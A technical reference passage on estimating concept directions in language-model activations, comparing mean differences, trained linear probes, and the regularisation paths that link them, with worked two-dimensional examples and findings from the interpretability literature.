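# Finding concept directions in neural networks: mean differences, trained linear probes and contrast-consistent search

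## What a concept direction is

A concept direction is a vector in a neural network's activation space that researchers propose as the network's representation of a concept, such as truth, positive sentiment or the French language. This space consists of the possible values of the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. If a concept has a direction there, researchers can use the activations to tell whether the concept applies to the input. They can also try to change the network's output by adding the vector to the activations, which is called steering.

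There are three common ways to compute the vector. With labelled examples, one can subtract the average activation of the examples without the concept from the average of those with it, or train a linear classifier and take its weights. Without labels, one can use contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a vector that assigns opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. The three methods generally return different vectors from the same data, and each vector changes with the sample, so it is unclear how much any of them reflects the network rather than the data or the method.

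### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits a statement such as "The city of Paris is in France." into tokens (words, pieces of words and punctuation marks) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers for each token, where d is several thousand in the larger models. Each list is called an activation. One can treat it as a point in d-dimensional space or as an arrow from the origin to that point.

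Even a short sentence yields hundreds of activations, so the researcher has to choose one. In *The Geometry of Truth*, the source of the city statements, Marks and Tegmark (2023) chose the activation from layer 15 of LLaMA-2-13B, an open language model from Meta, taken at the punctuation mark that ends the sentence. To test this choice beforehand, they ran the model on a prompt that ended with a false statement placing Chicago in Canada, replaced single activations with those from a run where the city was Toronto, and measured how much the probability of "TRUE" relative to "FALSE" changed. Activations at the end of the statement were among those that affected this probability. When they used the activation at the last word instead of the punctuation mark, the main variation sometimes came from the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether they were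 true or false.

The dot product of an activation **a** and a vector **w** gives a single score, found by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products: **w**·**a** = w₁a₁ + … + w_d a_d. When **w** has length one, the score measures how far **a** extends in the direction of **w**. For example, if d = 2, **w** = (0.6, 0.8), and the activations for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" are (4, 3) and (4, −1), the scores are 4.8 and 1.6.

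A linear probe is a classifier that adds a constant b to this dot product and predicts "true" when the sum is above zero. With b = −3.2, the two scores become 1.6 and −1.6. Researchers often convert the score s into a probability with the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which gives about 0.83 and 0.17. Moving the activation at right angles to **w** doesn't change the score.

Cosine similarity compares two directions and ignores length. It is the dot product divided by the product of the two lengths: 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, −1 for opposite ones. In the example, the arrow from the false activation to the true one is (0, 4), and its cosine similarity with **w** is 0.8, an angle of about 37 degrees. Both directions rank the true statement above the false one. With thousands of dimensions there is far more room for this kind of disagreement.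 Two directions drawn at random in d dimensions have a cosine that scatters around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.014 for d = 5,000. A cosine of 0.2 between two estimates can thus be well above chance and still amount to poor agreement. (Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so chance can produce larger values than this formula suggests.)

### How well a probe does

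A probe's accuracy on its training examples is almost useless when d is large. Unless the points are specially arranged, a linear probe can perfectly separate any d + 1 activations, whatever their labels. A probe with 5,000 weights will therefore fit 500 city statements without error even if coin tosses decided which were labeled "true" and which "false". Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, warned that probe measurements lose their meaning in this case. The remedy is to measure held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on examples not used to fit the probe. Marks and Tegmark fitted each probe on a random 80% of a dataset and used the other 20% when testing it on the same dataset.

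Accuracy depends on both the direction and the constant b, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) doesn't depend on b. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so random scoring gives 0.5 on average. For example, if three true statements score 2.1, 0.9 and 0.4 and two false ones score 0.6 and −1.0, the true statement scores higher in five of the six true–false pairs, and the AUROC is 0.83.

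A probe can score well on a single 80/20 split by chance. In k-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the data into k parts, fits the probe on all but one, and scores it on the part left out. The researcher repeats this until each part has been left out once, then averages the scores. With k = 5 and 100 statements, each round uses 80 statements for fitting and 20 for scoring. Each round also produces its own vector, and these vectors can differ a good deal even when the average score is stable.

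The methods have separate histories, though the statistics behind some of them go back to Ronald Fisher's discriminant analysis of 1936. By 2013 researchers had noticed regular offsets between word vectors, with the step from "king" to "queen" roughly matching that from "man" to "woman". Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the training of classifiers on such vectors to two studies from 2015, which predicted grammatical and semantic properties of words. Alain and Bengio then fitted linear classifiers, which they called "probes", at every layer of image-recognition networks, training them separately from the networks. In one network, ResNet-50, the probes' error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the deepest layer they tested. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) studied the vector itself. Its concept activation vector is perpendicular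 to the boundary that separates, say, pictures of striped things from random pictures, and the paper measured how the network's score for "zebra" responds to a small step along that vector. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which doesn't need labels. A year later Marks and Tegmark argued for using the difference between class means, which they called mass-mean probing.

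### The assumption of a line

Each of these procedures outputs a vector whether or not anything in the network corresponds to it. Kim and colleagues pointed out that even a randomly chosen set of pictures will produce a concept activation vector. The reason to expect a vector to correspond to a concept is the linear representation hypothesis, the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions. In the simplest form of this hypothesis, an activation is a sum of contributions, one of which is c**v**, where the vector **v** is the same for every input and the number c measures how strongly the concept is present. If the concept is truth, correcting "Paris is in Japan" to "Paris is in France" would move the activation along the same line as correcting a false statement about Chicago.

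Networks may represent some concepts as directions but not others. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features networks use are linear directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. Several language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a circle, and the numbers in addition problems along a spiral. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), the strong version is almost certainly false for transformer language models, although directions approximate many concepts well enough to be useful. A concept with a curved arrangement in one task may still have a straight one in another. For example, *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a Qwen language model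 that relies on linear representations of numbers to compare them.

The weak version, by contrast, cannot be refuted, because a defender can always reply that the failed concept was not among the "some". Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset. The feature matters because, for example, a model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello represented the board state linearly, but not in the terms that researchers tried first. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

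The evidence that truth has a direction is encouraging but uneven. Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations of their city statements along the two directions of greatest variance and saw true and false ones separate clearly. They then added negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in France"). In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for negated statements is opposite to the one for the original statements. The two directions are at right angles in later layers and align only in layers after that. A "truth direction" taken from an early layer would therefore misclassify negated statements.

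### Three claims about one vector

Suppose that somebody offers a vector **v** as the truth direction of a model. There are at least three things they might mean.

- *Reading.* The score **v**·**a** separates true from false statements, including statements that had no part in finding **v**.
- *Movement.* When a statement changes from false to true and nothing else about it changes, its activation moves along **v**.
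- *Use.* The model's output depends on where the activation lies along **v**, so that shifting the activation along **v** changes the answer.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, drew almost the same distinction, under the names measurement, subspace and intervention. They noted that it is not clear in advance how the three relate, and gave an example in which the direction used to read a concept differs from the direction of movement when the concept changes. If the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French could gain accuracy by giving some weight to gender. Its weights would then point partly along gender, even though translating a sentence into French does not change the gender of the person it is about.

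There is also a mathematical reason to distinguish reading from movement, set out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026). A probe's weights and a displacement between activations are both lists of d numbers, but they behave differently under a change of units. Suppose both equal (1, 1). If we express the first coordinate in units ten times smaller, its values grow tenfold and the displacement becomes (10, 1), but the weights must become (0.1, 1) for the probe to give the same scores. Their cosine similarity drops from 1 to about 0.2, although the data and predictions are unchanged. A trained network does come with fixed coordinates, and at some places in it a cosine is reasonable to report. At others, such as the query and key vectors inside attention, one can rescale the coordinates without changing the model's output, so angles there have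 no fixed meaning.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe finds requires separate evidence. The probe is trained after the model, on the model's activations, and plays no part in the model's computation. Belinkov regards this disconnect as a main limitation of probing, citing a control experiment by Ravichander and colleagues. They trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations. Good held-out accuracy therefore establishes that the information is available at that layer, but not whether any later layer uses it.

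Park and colleagues proved that the three claims are equivalent under certain conditions. They replace the ordinary dot product with another inner product, under which concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. The vector for measuring a concept is then the same as the vector for intervening on it. But their proof covers only the model's final layer, and Lee and colleagues note that researchers tend to find the clearest directions and the most effective interventions in the middle layers. So for the activations that people mostly study, each of the three claims has to be tested separately.

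### Structural directions

The three claims, about reading, movement and use, all take the vector as given, but the vector is estimated from a sample. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2026) describes what can happen when an analyst repeats the procedure of Kim and colleagues with new random pictures. The same concept in the same model may score 0.7 in one run, which suggests that the concept favours the class in question, and 0.5 in the next, which means that it has no consistent influence. A fourth requirement is therefore that separate samples produce nearly the same vector.

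A *structural direction* is a concept direction that reproduces across samples, follows the concept across different kinds of data (in both the reading and the movement sense) and is used by the model. The term and definition are specific to this reference. Each condition is a matter of degree, with no set cutoff. The definition applies to one model, layer and token position at a time, for the reasons Lee and colleagues give.

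Reproducibility is probably the easiest condition to meet and the easiest to overrate. "Paris" and "France" are closely associated as well as correctly matched, and Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model might represent close association instead of truth. If a direction tracked association, a larger sample of plain city statements would only make the estimate of that direction more precise. A structural direction matters for claims about the model itself, but someone who wants a classifier for one fixed kind of text needs little beyond reading.

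### Notation

Each of the n labelled examples has an activation of d numbers. The vectors μ₊ and μ₋ are the mean activations of the examples with and without the concept, which in the running example are the true and false statements. The within-class covariance Σ describes how activations vary among examples that share a label. It is the covariance matrix of what remains after subtracting each activation's class mean. Burns and colleagues use nearly the same symbols, μ⁺ and μ⁻, for the mean activations of the "Yes" and "No" versions of a set of questions. Each of those groups contains both true and false statements.

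The two means together contain 2d numbers, while Σ is a d × d matrix with d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or about 12.5 million for d = 5,000. Datasets of true and false statements often have at most a few thousand rows.

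## The difference between class means

The mean difference is the easiest concept direction to compute. It requires labelled examples but no training, and the only choices are the layer and token position. A researcher runs the model on every example, records one activation from each, averages the activations in each class and subtracts the negative class's average from the positive class's: Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋.

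In a made-up two-dimensional example, the true statements "Paris is in France" and "Chicago is in the United States" have activations (4, 3) and (1, 2), and the false statements "Paris is in Japan" and "Chicago is in Canada" have activations (4, −1) and (2, −1). The class means are (2.5, 2.5) for the true statements and (3, −1) for the false ones, so the mean difference is (−0.5, 3.5). Dividing by its length, about 3.54, gives the unit vector (−0.14, 0.99). The true statements then score 2.40 and 1.84, and the false ones score −1.56 and −1.27.

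A classifier also needs a threshold, usually the score of the point halfway between the two means, which is 0.35 here. This threshold is best if the classes are equally common and their scores follow normal distributions with the same variance. Otherwise, it is safer to choose the threshold using labelled examples. Marks and Tegmark subtract the mean of the whole dataset from every activation and set the threshold at zero, which is equivalent to using the halfway point when the classes are the same size.

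Normalising the vector discards its length, which is the distance between the class averages. The length doesn't change how the examples rank, but it affects how much adding the vector changes activations. Contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common steering method, adds the mean difference to activations.

### Paired and unpaired examples

In the example above, each city appears once in each class, so we could also subtract within each pair, which gives (0, 4) for Paris and (−1, 3) for Chicago, and then average the results. This gives (−0.5, 3.5) again. The two methods agree whenever every example belongs to exactly one pair. Pairing the data still affects which other features can contribute to the result, because whatever "Paris" adds to both activations cancels in the subtraction. If the true and false statements were about different cities, one class might contain more European cities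 than the other, and the mean difference would include a small "European" component. With random samples, this component shrinks as the sample grows, but if the two classes come from different sources, it may never disappear.

Marks and Tegmark generated one true and one false statement for each city, and chose the country for each false statement in proportion to how often countries occurred in the true statements. Without this step, statements ending in "China" might have been true more often than false, and the word would have contributed to the supposed truth direction.

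Subtracting one member of a pair from the other removes only what the two share. In *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026), researchers sought a direction for each written word. They rendered the word on 96 background images and compared each image with a control that had the same background and a scrambled version of the lettering. The background cancels, but the average difference still contains everything that distinguishes legible writing from scrambled marks, regardless of the word. They therefore subtracted the average vector for a whole vocabulary from each word's vector. For some comparisons, the vocabulary contained 1,481 words and names and 80 pseudowords.

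### A nuisance feature in two dimensions

Even when the mean difference points exactly along the concept, it can be a poor classifier. Suppose a concept adds (1, 0) to the activation when present and (−1, 0) when absent. A second feature, independent of the concept, adds a random amount with mean zero and variance 4 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Noise adds variance of 0.25 on each axis. All the random amounts are normally distributed, and the two classes are equally common.

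The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0), which points exactly in the concept's direction. Classifying with it uses only the first coordinate. That coordinate also contains 0.6 times the nuisance feature, so its variance within a class is 0.36 × 4 + 0.25 = 1.69, and its standard deviation is 1.3. Examples with the concept have an average score of 1, and about 22% of them score below zero, so the accuracy is about 78%.

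We can do better by reading along (0.8, −0.6), at right angles to the nuisance. The concept then contributes only ±0.8, but the standard deviation drops to 0.5 and accuracy rises to about 94.5%. The best linear classifier uses a direction close to this one, called the discriminant direction. Fisher's linear discriminant analysis computes it as Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), the mean difference multiplied by the inverse of the within-class covariance.

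In this example Σ has the rows (1.69, 1.92) and (1.92, 2.81), and the discriminant direction is proportional to (2.81, −1.92). It lies 34° from the mean difference and reaches about 95% accuracy. Multiplying by the inverse covariance divides each component of the mean difference by the variance in that direction. The mean difference has a component of 1.2 along the nuisance direction, where the variance is 4.25, and one of 1.6 at right angles to it, where the variance is 0.25. Dividing gives 0.28 and 6.4, so very little of the nuisance direction is left. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, point out that when both classes are normal with the same covariance, no score has a higher AUROC than the discriminant score.

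Marks and Tegmark define a mass-mean probe for each of the two vectors. With centred data and σ for the logistic function, the probes are

p(**a**) = σ(Δμ·**a**) and p_iid(**a**) = σ((Σ⁻¹Δμ)·**a**).

The label "iid" stands for "independent and identically distributed". Marks and Tegmark use this corrected probe only on held-out examples from the dataset that supplied Σ, and the plain one on every other dataset, because the correction can reduce accuracy when the nuisance feature changes. If the nuisance feature in the example lay along (0.6, −0.8) in new data, the mean difference would still give 78% accuracy, but the discriminant direction from the original data would fall from 95% to 66%, because it would cancel a nuisance feature that is no longer there and pick up the new one.

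The correction gives the same scores as whitening the activations and then taking the ordinary mean difference. Whitening is a change of units that gives the activations a variance of one in every direction within a class.

Marks and Tegmark introduced the plain mean difference because they wanted to find the direction along which the model represents truth and expected a trained classifier's direction to tilt away from it. If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes, many of its feature directions cannot be at right angles to one another. Nuisance features that overlap with the concept would then be common, and so would disagreements like the 34° one in the example.

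### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

With real activations there is an obstacle to computing Σ⁻¹. A covariance matrix estimated from n examples in two classes has rank at most n − 2. With 1,000 examples and 5,000 dimensions, it has no inverse. The usual remedy is to add a constant λ to every entry on its diagonal:

**w**_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋).

The component of the mean difference along a direction of variance e (an eigenvector of Σ) is now divided by e + λ instead of e. When λ is much larger than all the variances, every component shrinks by nearly the same factor and the mean difference keeps its direction. When λ is small, the covariance correction is almost complete. The formula therefore describes a continuous path between the two directions. In the two-dimensional example, whose average variance per axis is 2.25, the path looks like this:

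| λ | Direction | Angle from the mean difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.83, −0.56) | 34° | 95% |
| 2.25 | (0.93, −0.35) | 21° | 89% |
| 22.5 | (1.00, −0.08) | 4° | 80% |
| ∞ | (1, 0) | 0° | 78% |

Sadeghi and Becker show that when Σ has no inverse, the small-λ end of the path approaches the part of the mean difference that is perpendicular to every direction in which training examples vary within a class, rather than Fisher's discriminant. Along that vector, all training examples of one class get exactly the same score, but only because there are so few of them.

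Sadeghi and Becker followed the path in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. They used true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and positive and negative reviews from Yelp. Because the scale of the activations differs enormously between models, they expressed λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension. (τ is about 0.01 in their LLaMA model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma.)

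In all six combinations of model and concept, reading worked best near λ = τ, where the AUROC on held-out examples was 0.96–0.98, compared with only 0.60–0.89 at the mean difference. Steering worked best closer to the mean difference than reading did in all six. The directions were much further apart than in the two-dimensional example. Vectors at the discriminant end had a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, an angle of roughly 63° to 75°. In Gemma, the mean difference had a large component that helped with neither reading nor steering.

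These figures suggest that the plain mean difference is a poor default for a classifier, at least on text as varied as reviews and free-form answers. Marks and Tegmark found it about as accurate as other probes in their two larger models, but they had built their main datasets to vary little in anything except truth, which left less nuisance variation for the covariance correction to remove.

### Filters and patterns

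Neuroscientists encountered the same disagreement when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) contrast two users of such a classifier. Someone building a brain–computer interface wants to know which movement a patient is imagining, while a surgeon wants to know which part of the brain produces the signal. A surgeon who trusted the classifier's weights could cut in the wrong place.

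Their simplest example has two sensors. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second reading from the first, so its weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets as much weight as the first although it records none of the brain signal. In another of their examples, the class means differ only on the first channel, but the optimal weights are (1, 2), so the channel without class information gets twice the weight. Using both channels raises the correlation between score and label from 0.83 to 0.92.

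Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, because it extracts the signal from the measurements. The corresponding pattern gives the strength and sign of the signal in each channel. In a neural network, the filter is the best direction for reading a concept, and the pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes.

A linear filter can be converted into a pattern. One multiplies the weight vector by the covariance of the activations and divides by the variance of the score, which affects only the length. For the discriminant direction, multiplying by the within-class covariance simply undoes the inverse: Σ Σ⁻¹Δμ = Δμ. The formula of Haufe and colleagues uses the covariance of all activations together, which also includes the gap between the classes. If p is the share of positive examples, this total covariance is Σ + p(1 − p)ΔμΔμᵀ, and multiplying it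 by the discriminant direction gives

(1 + p(1 − p) ΔμᵀΣ⁻¹Δμ) Δμ.

The expression in the first brackets is a single number, about 3.6 in the two-dimensional example, so the result still points along the mean difference.

The identity is exact for the discriminant direction and seems to hold closely for trained probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports results for 150 probes, one for each of 25 tasks at three layers in two language models. The median cosine between a probe's pattern and the mean difference was 0.99, while the median cosine between the pattern and the probe's weights was 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other. The mean difference also varied less than the weights when the training questions changed.

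*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives another description of what the mean difference optimises. For any direction of length one, let R² be the squared correlation between the score and the label, and let V be the total variance of the activations in that direction. If the two classes are equally common, the squared gap between their average scores is 4R²V. The mean difference has the largest gap of all such directions, so it maximises R²V, while the discriminant direction maximises R² alone. In the two-dimensional example, the mean difference has an R² of 0.37 and a V of 2.69, while the discriminant has an R² of 0.73 and a V of 0.94.

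This suggests choosing the direction that maximises R²V^γ, a method known as continuum regression. It gives the discriminant direction at γ = 0 and the mean difference at γ = 1. Setting the derivative to zero shows that for γ below 1 the solutions are members of the λ family, with λ = γV/(1 − γ). As γ grows beyond 1, the label matters less and the solution moves past the mean difference, towards the direction in which the activations vary most.

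Fel and colleagues compared these directions on Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land and water birds against land or water backgrounds. A classifier trained on these pictures may learn to recognise the background instead of the bird. For a range of values of γ, they estimated a direction for the background and trained classifiers on fixed activations, with a penalty for relying on that direction. They measured worst-group accuracy, which is a classifier's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background.

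The discriminant end of the family did worst, with accuracy of about 61% for a linear classifier and 63% for a nonlinear one. An ordinary logistic probe with penalised weights did better. Within the family, accuracy rose quickly towards the mean difference, stayed level for γ between about 1 and 2, and fell beyond that. Near γ = 1.5, the nonlinear classifier did about 1.5 percentage points better than at the mean difference.

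The result fits the theory. A penalty on the filter restricts a direction along which the activations hardly vary, and the classifier can still use the background through other directions. But the result comes from one dataset and one kind of intervention, and because of the plateau, it doesn't show that the mean difference is better than nearby directions. The derivation also assumes that the unwanted concept varies independently of everything else in the data used to estimate its direction. If it doesn't, the pattern also contains other features.

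### What happens when the mean difference is removed

In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues proved a theorem about concept erasure that gives the mean difference a special role without assuming normal distributions or equal covariances. If all classes have the same mean activation, no affine predictor (a linear probe with a constant term) can do better than the best constant output. As Marks and Tegmark restate it, the theorem assumes that the activations have a finite mean and that the loss is convex in the predictor's output, as the usual cross-entropy loss is. The proof works because equal class means give any linear score the same average in every class, and under a convex loss, variation around that average cannot reduce the expected loss.

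For a concept with two values, neutralising the mean difference is therefore both necessary and sufficient to remove all linearly available information about the concept, as EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind *LEACE*, explains in a blog post. In the two-dimensional example, deleting the component along (1, 0) leaves only the second coordinate, which averages zero in both classes, and no linear probe can do better than 50% accuracy. Deleting the component along the discriminant direction instead leaves the class means 1.13 apart, and a new linear probe can still reach 61%.

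If the label of each example is known, the erasure can be done by subtraction. In a later post, EleutherAI derives a formula that subtracts a multiple of the mean difference from each activation. The multiple is the example's label (0 or 1) minus the average label. This shifts the mean of each class to the overall mean. Every activation moves along the same line, by an amount that depends only on its class.

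The theorem covers only linear classifiers. A curved boundary can still distinguish two classes that have the same mean but different spreads. The theorem also applies to any labels, even ones assigned by coin toss. The two class means would then differ slightly by chance, and subtracting that difference would prevent any linear classifier from predicting the labels from those activations. So the mean difference's role in erasure is not evidence that the network represents a concept along that direction.

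### Features whose averages differ

So far the nuisance feature has had the same average in both classes. If it instead averages +0.5 in examples with the concept and −0.5 in those without, with a variance of 4 around each average, the mean difference becomes 2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8), which is 17° away from the concept direction. If the activation is a sum of features, each along its own direction, the mean difference contains every feature whose average differs between the classes, in proportion to that difference.

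Testing on data with the same imbalance does not reveal the tilt. Accuracy rises slightly, from 78% to 79%, because the nuisance feature now carries some information about the label. On data where the feature is balanced again, the tilted vector is only 71% accurate.

In this example the discriminant direction turns by only about 2°, because the nuisance varies so much within each class that a gap of one unit between the class means is weak evidence of the label. Without that variation, if the nuisance were exactly +0.5 in one class and −0.5 in the other, the within-class covariance would be the same in all directions. The discriminant would then coincide with the mean difference, which is 17° off.

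Such overlaps are hard to interpret in a real model. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi, 2025) uses 1,280 syllogisms. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and the paper defines a conclusion as plausible if it is true in the real world. The researchers computed one mean difference for validity and another for plausibility, each at the last token before the model's answer. In two Qwen models, the average cosine between these two vectors across layers was 0.53 to 0.64. The average cosine between validity and two control concepts was between −0.17 and 0.13.

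Bertolazzi and colleagues read this as evidence that the models represent validity and plausibility in similar ways. But they had sorted the examples by the model's answers instead of the correct ones, because they wanted to study the model's judgments of validity. Without step-by-step reasoning, one model labeled 32.5% of invalid arguments valid when the conclusion was plausible, and about 2% when it was implausible. The arguments it labeled valid therefore included disproportionately many with plausible conclusions. As a result, the difference between the class means would point partly along the plausibility direction even if the model represented the two concepts as perpendicular directions.

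This cannot explain the whole overlap, because when the other model reasoned step by step, its answers hardly depended on plausibility and the cosine was still in the same range. To remove the contribution of the surplus, a researcher could compute the validity vector separately for arguments with plausible conclusions and those with implausible ones, then average the two vectors. Plausibility would cancel within each group. The same procedure works for any feature recorded for every example, but not for unrecorded features.

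## Logistic regression and support vector machines

Unlike the mean difference, which gives all examples in a class the same influence on the direction, a trained linear probe gives more influence to examples that are hard to classify. Training adjusts the weight vector **w** and the constant b to minimise a loss, which measures how badly the probe's scores fit the labels. The resulting **w** is used as the concept direction. Most of these probes use logistic regression. A linear support vector machine (SVM) has the same form but a different loss.

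### How much each example counts

Let the label y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The margin of an example is m = y(**w**·**a** + b), which is positive if the probe classifies the example correctly and grows as the score moves further to the correct side. Logistic regression minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−m)), and an SVM minimises the average of the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m).

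An example's influence on the solution, q, is the rate at which its loss falls as its margin m grows. For the logistic loss, q is σ(−m), the probability the probe assigns to the wrong label. For the hinge loss, q is 1 when the margin is below 1 and 0 when it is above 1.

| Margin | Logistic loss | Logistic influence | Hinge loss | Hinge influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 3 | 1 |
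| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Training usually includes a ridge penalty, an added cost of (λ/2)‖**w**‖² that discourages large weights. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

**w** = (1/(nλ)) Σ qᵢyᵢ**a**ᵢ.

If the penalty doesn't apply to b, the influences also have the same total in both classes. The direction is therefore still a difference between two class averages, but the averages are weighted. The mean difference weights all examples equally. Logistic regression gives every example some weight, and most to those it gets wrong. An SVM ignores every example with a margin above 1, so its direction depends only on the remaining ones, the support vectors. (An example with a margin of exactly 1 can have any influence between 0 and 1.)

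Researchers use both losses to find concept directions. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) fitted a logistic probe and an SVM to separate rhetorical questions from questions that ask for information, and computed the mean difference for comparison.

### More dimensions than examples

A linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly when the activations have more dimensions (d) than there are examples (n). Any **w** and b that satisfy **w**·**a**ᵢ + b = yᵢ for every example give a perfect fit, and this system of n equations in d + 1 unknowns usually has infinitely many solutions.

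In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked how often a linear boundary perfectly separates the classes in real activations. They trained SVMs with very weak penalties on six datasets, at 28 layers for each. In 152 of the 168 cases, the SVM made no errors on the training data. The share was lowest for CounterFact, a set of factual statements, at 22 of 28 layers. The training algorithm sometimes stopped before converging, so the test can miss cases where a perfect separator exists.

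Logistic regression has no solution when the two classes can be perfectly separated, unless there is a penalty on large weights. The four city statements from the previous section are an example, with activations (4, 3) and (1, 2) for the true ones and (4, −1) and (2, −1) for the false ones. The weights (−0.2, 0.6) with b = 0 classify all four correctly, with an average logistic loss of 0.29. Doubling the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss to 0.11. Multiplying the original weights by ten lowers it to about 0.00003. The loss approaches zero as the weights grow but never reaches it, so no set of weights minimizes it.

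### The maximum-margin direction

Although the length of **w** grows without limit, its direction converges. As all margins grow, the influence of an example with margin m becomes nearly proportional to e^(−m). Small differences in margin then produce large differences in influence, and eventually only the examples closest to the boundary affect the direction. With weights (−1, 3), "Paris is in Japan" has a margin of 7 and the other three statements have margins of 5, so its influence is about a seventh of theirs. With weights five times as large, the ratio is about 1 to 22,000.

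*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) considers logistic regression without a penalty or a constant term, trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. It proves that if the data are separable, the weights converge in direction to the maximum-margin separator, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. An SVM that must classify every example correctly gives the same direction.

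In the city example, the maximum-margin direction is (−1, 3), which joins the two Chicago statements. It lies about 10° from the mean difference, (−0.5, 3.5). The two directions are sensitive to different changes in the data. If "Paris is in Japan" had the activation (10, −1) instead of (4, −1), the mean difference would change to (−3.5, 3.5), while the maximum-margin direction would stay the same. If "Chicago is in Canada" moved from (2, −1) to (1, −1), the maximum-margin direction would turn by 18° and the mean difference by only 8°.

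A large margin is a reasonable goal for a classifier. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points to mathematical bounds under which predictors with large margins do well on new data. But these bounds concern accuracy, and a direction that depends on a few borderline examples may still be a poor estimate of how the network represents the concept.

In practice, an unpenalised probe may never get close to the maximum-margin separator. Soudry and colleagues showed that its direction converges very slowly, only logarithmically in the convergence of the loss. Cutting the loss from a thousandth to a millionth would only roughly halve the remaining error in the direction. If training starts from zero weights and the classes are equally large, the first step points along the mean difference. A researcher who stops after a fixed number of steps therefore gets a vector partway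 from the mean difference to the maximum-margin separator, and its direction depends on the number of steps.

### The ridge penalty

With the ridge penalty, the solution no longer depends on when training stops. The penalty grows with the length of **w**, so for any λ above zero there is a single best **w** of finite length. When λ is very small and the data are separable, its direction is close to the maximum-margin direction.

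At the other extreme, a very strong penalty turns logistic regression into the mean difference. Let p be the share of true statements in the training data. If **w** is zero, the best the probe can do is to give every statement the same probability p of being true. Each true statement then has an influence of 1 − p and each false one an influence of p. Averaging over the data, the gradient of the loss at **w** = 0 is

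−p(1 − p)(μ₊ − μ₋).

The gradient of the penalty is λ**w**. When λ is large, the weights stay so close to zero that the gradient of the loss hardly changes, and the two gradients cancel at

**w** ≈ (p(1 − p)/λ)(μ₊ − μ₋).

This is the mean difference multiplied by a small number. An SVM also gives a small multiple of the mean difference if the classes are the same size, because when the weights are tiny, every example has a margin below 1 and therefore the same influence.

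As its penalty varies, logistic regression thus gives a range of directions similar to the λ family of the previous section. Both have the mean difference at one end, but their other ends can differ. Sadeghi and Becker note that with unlimited data from two normal distributions with equal covariance, logistic regression gives the discriminant direction. With fewer examples than dimensions, a weakly penalised probe instead tends towards the maximum margin direction, so they draw conclusions only about the λ family, not about trained probes.

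Researchers can't choose λ by how well the probe fits the training data, because a weaker penalty always fits them at least as well. They usually set aside some examples as validation data, fit a probe for each of a range of values of λ, and keep the value with the highest validation accuracy. They then report the probe's accuracy on a third set of examples, the test data.

This procedure finds the best penalty for reading a concept, which may not be the best for changing the model's output. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) makes this point about ridge regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. In ridge regression, a stronger penalty can make predictions less accurate but produce a direction whose effect on the model is closer to the intended one. The paper's theory doesn't cover logistic probes, and its language-model results come from one model.

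### Standardised features

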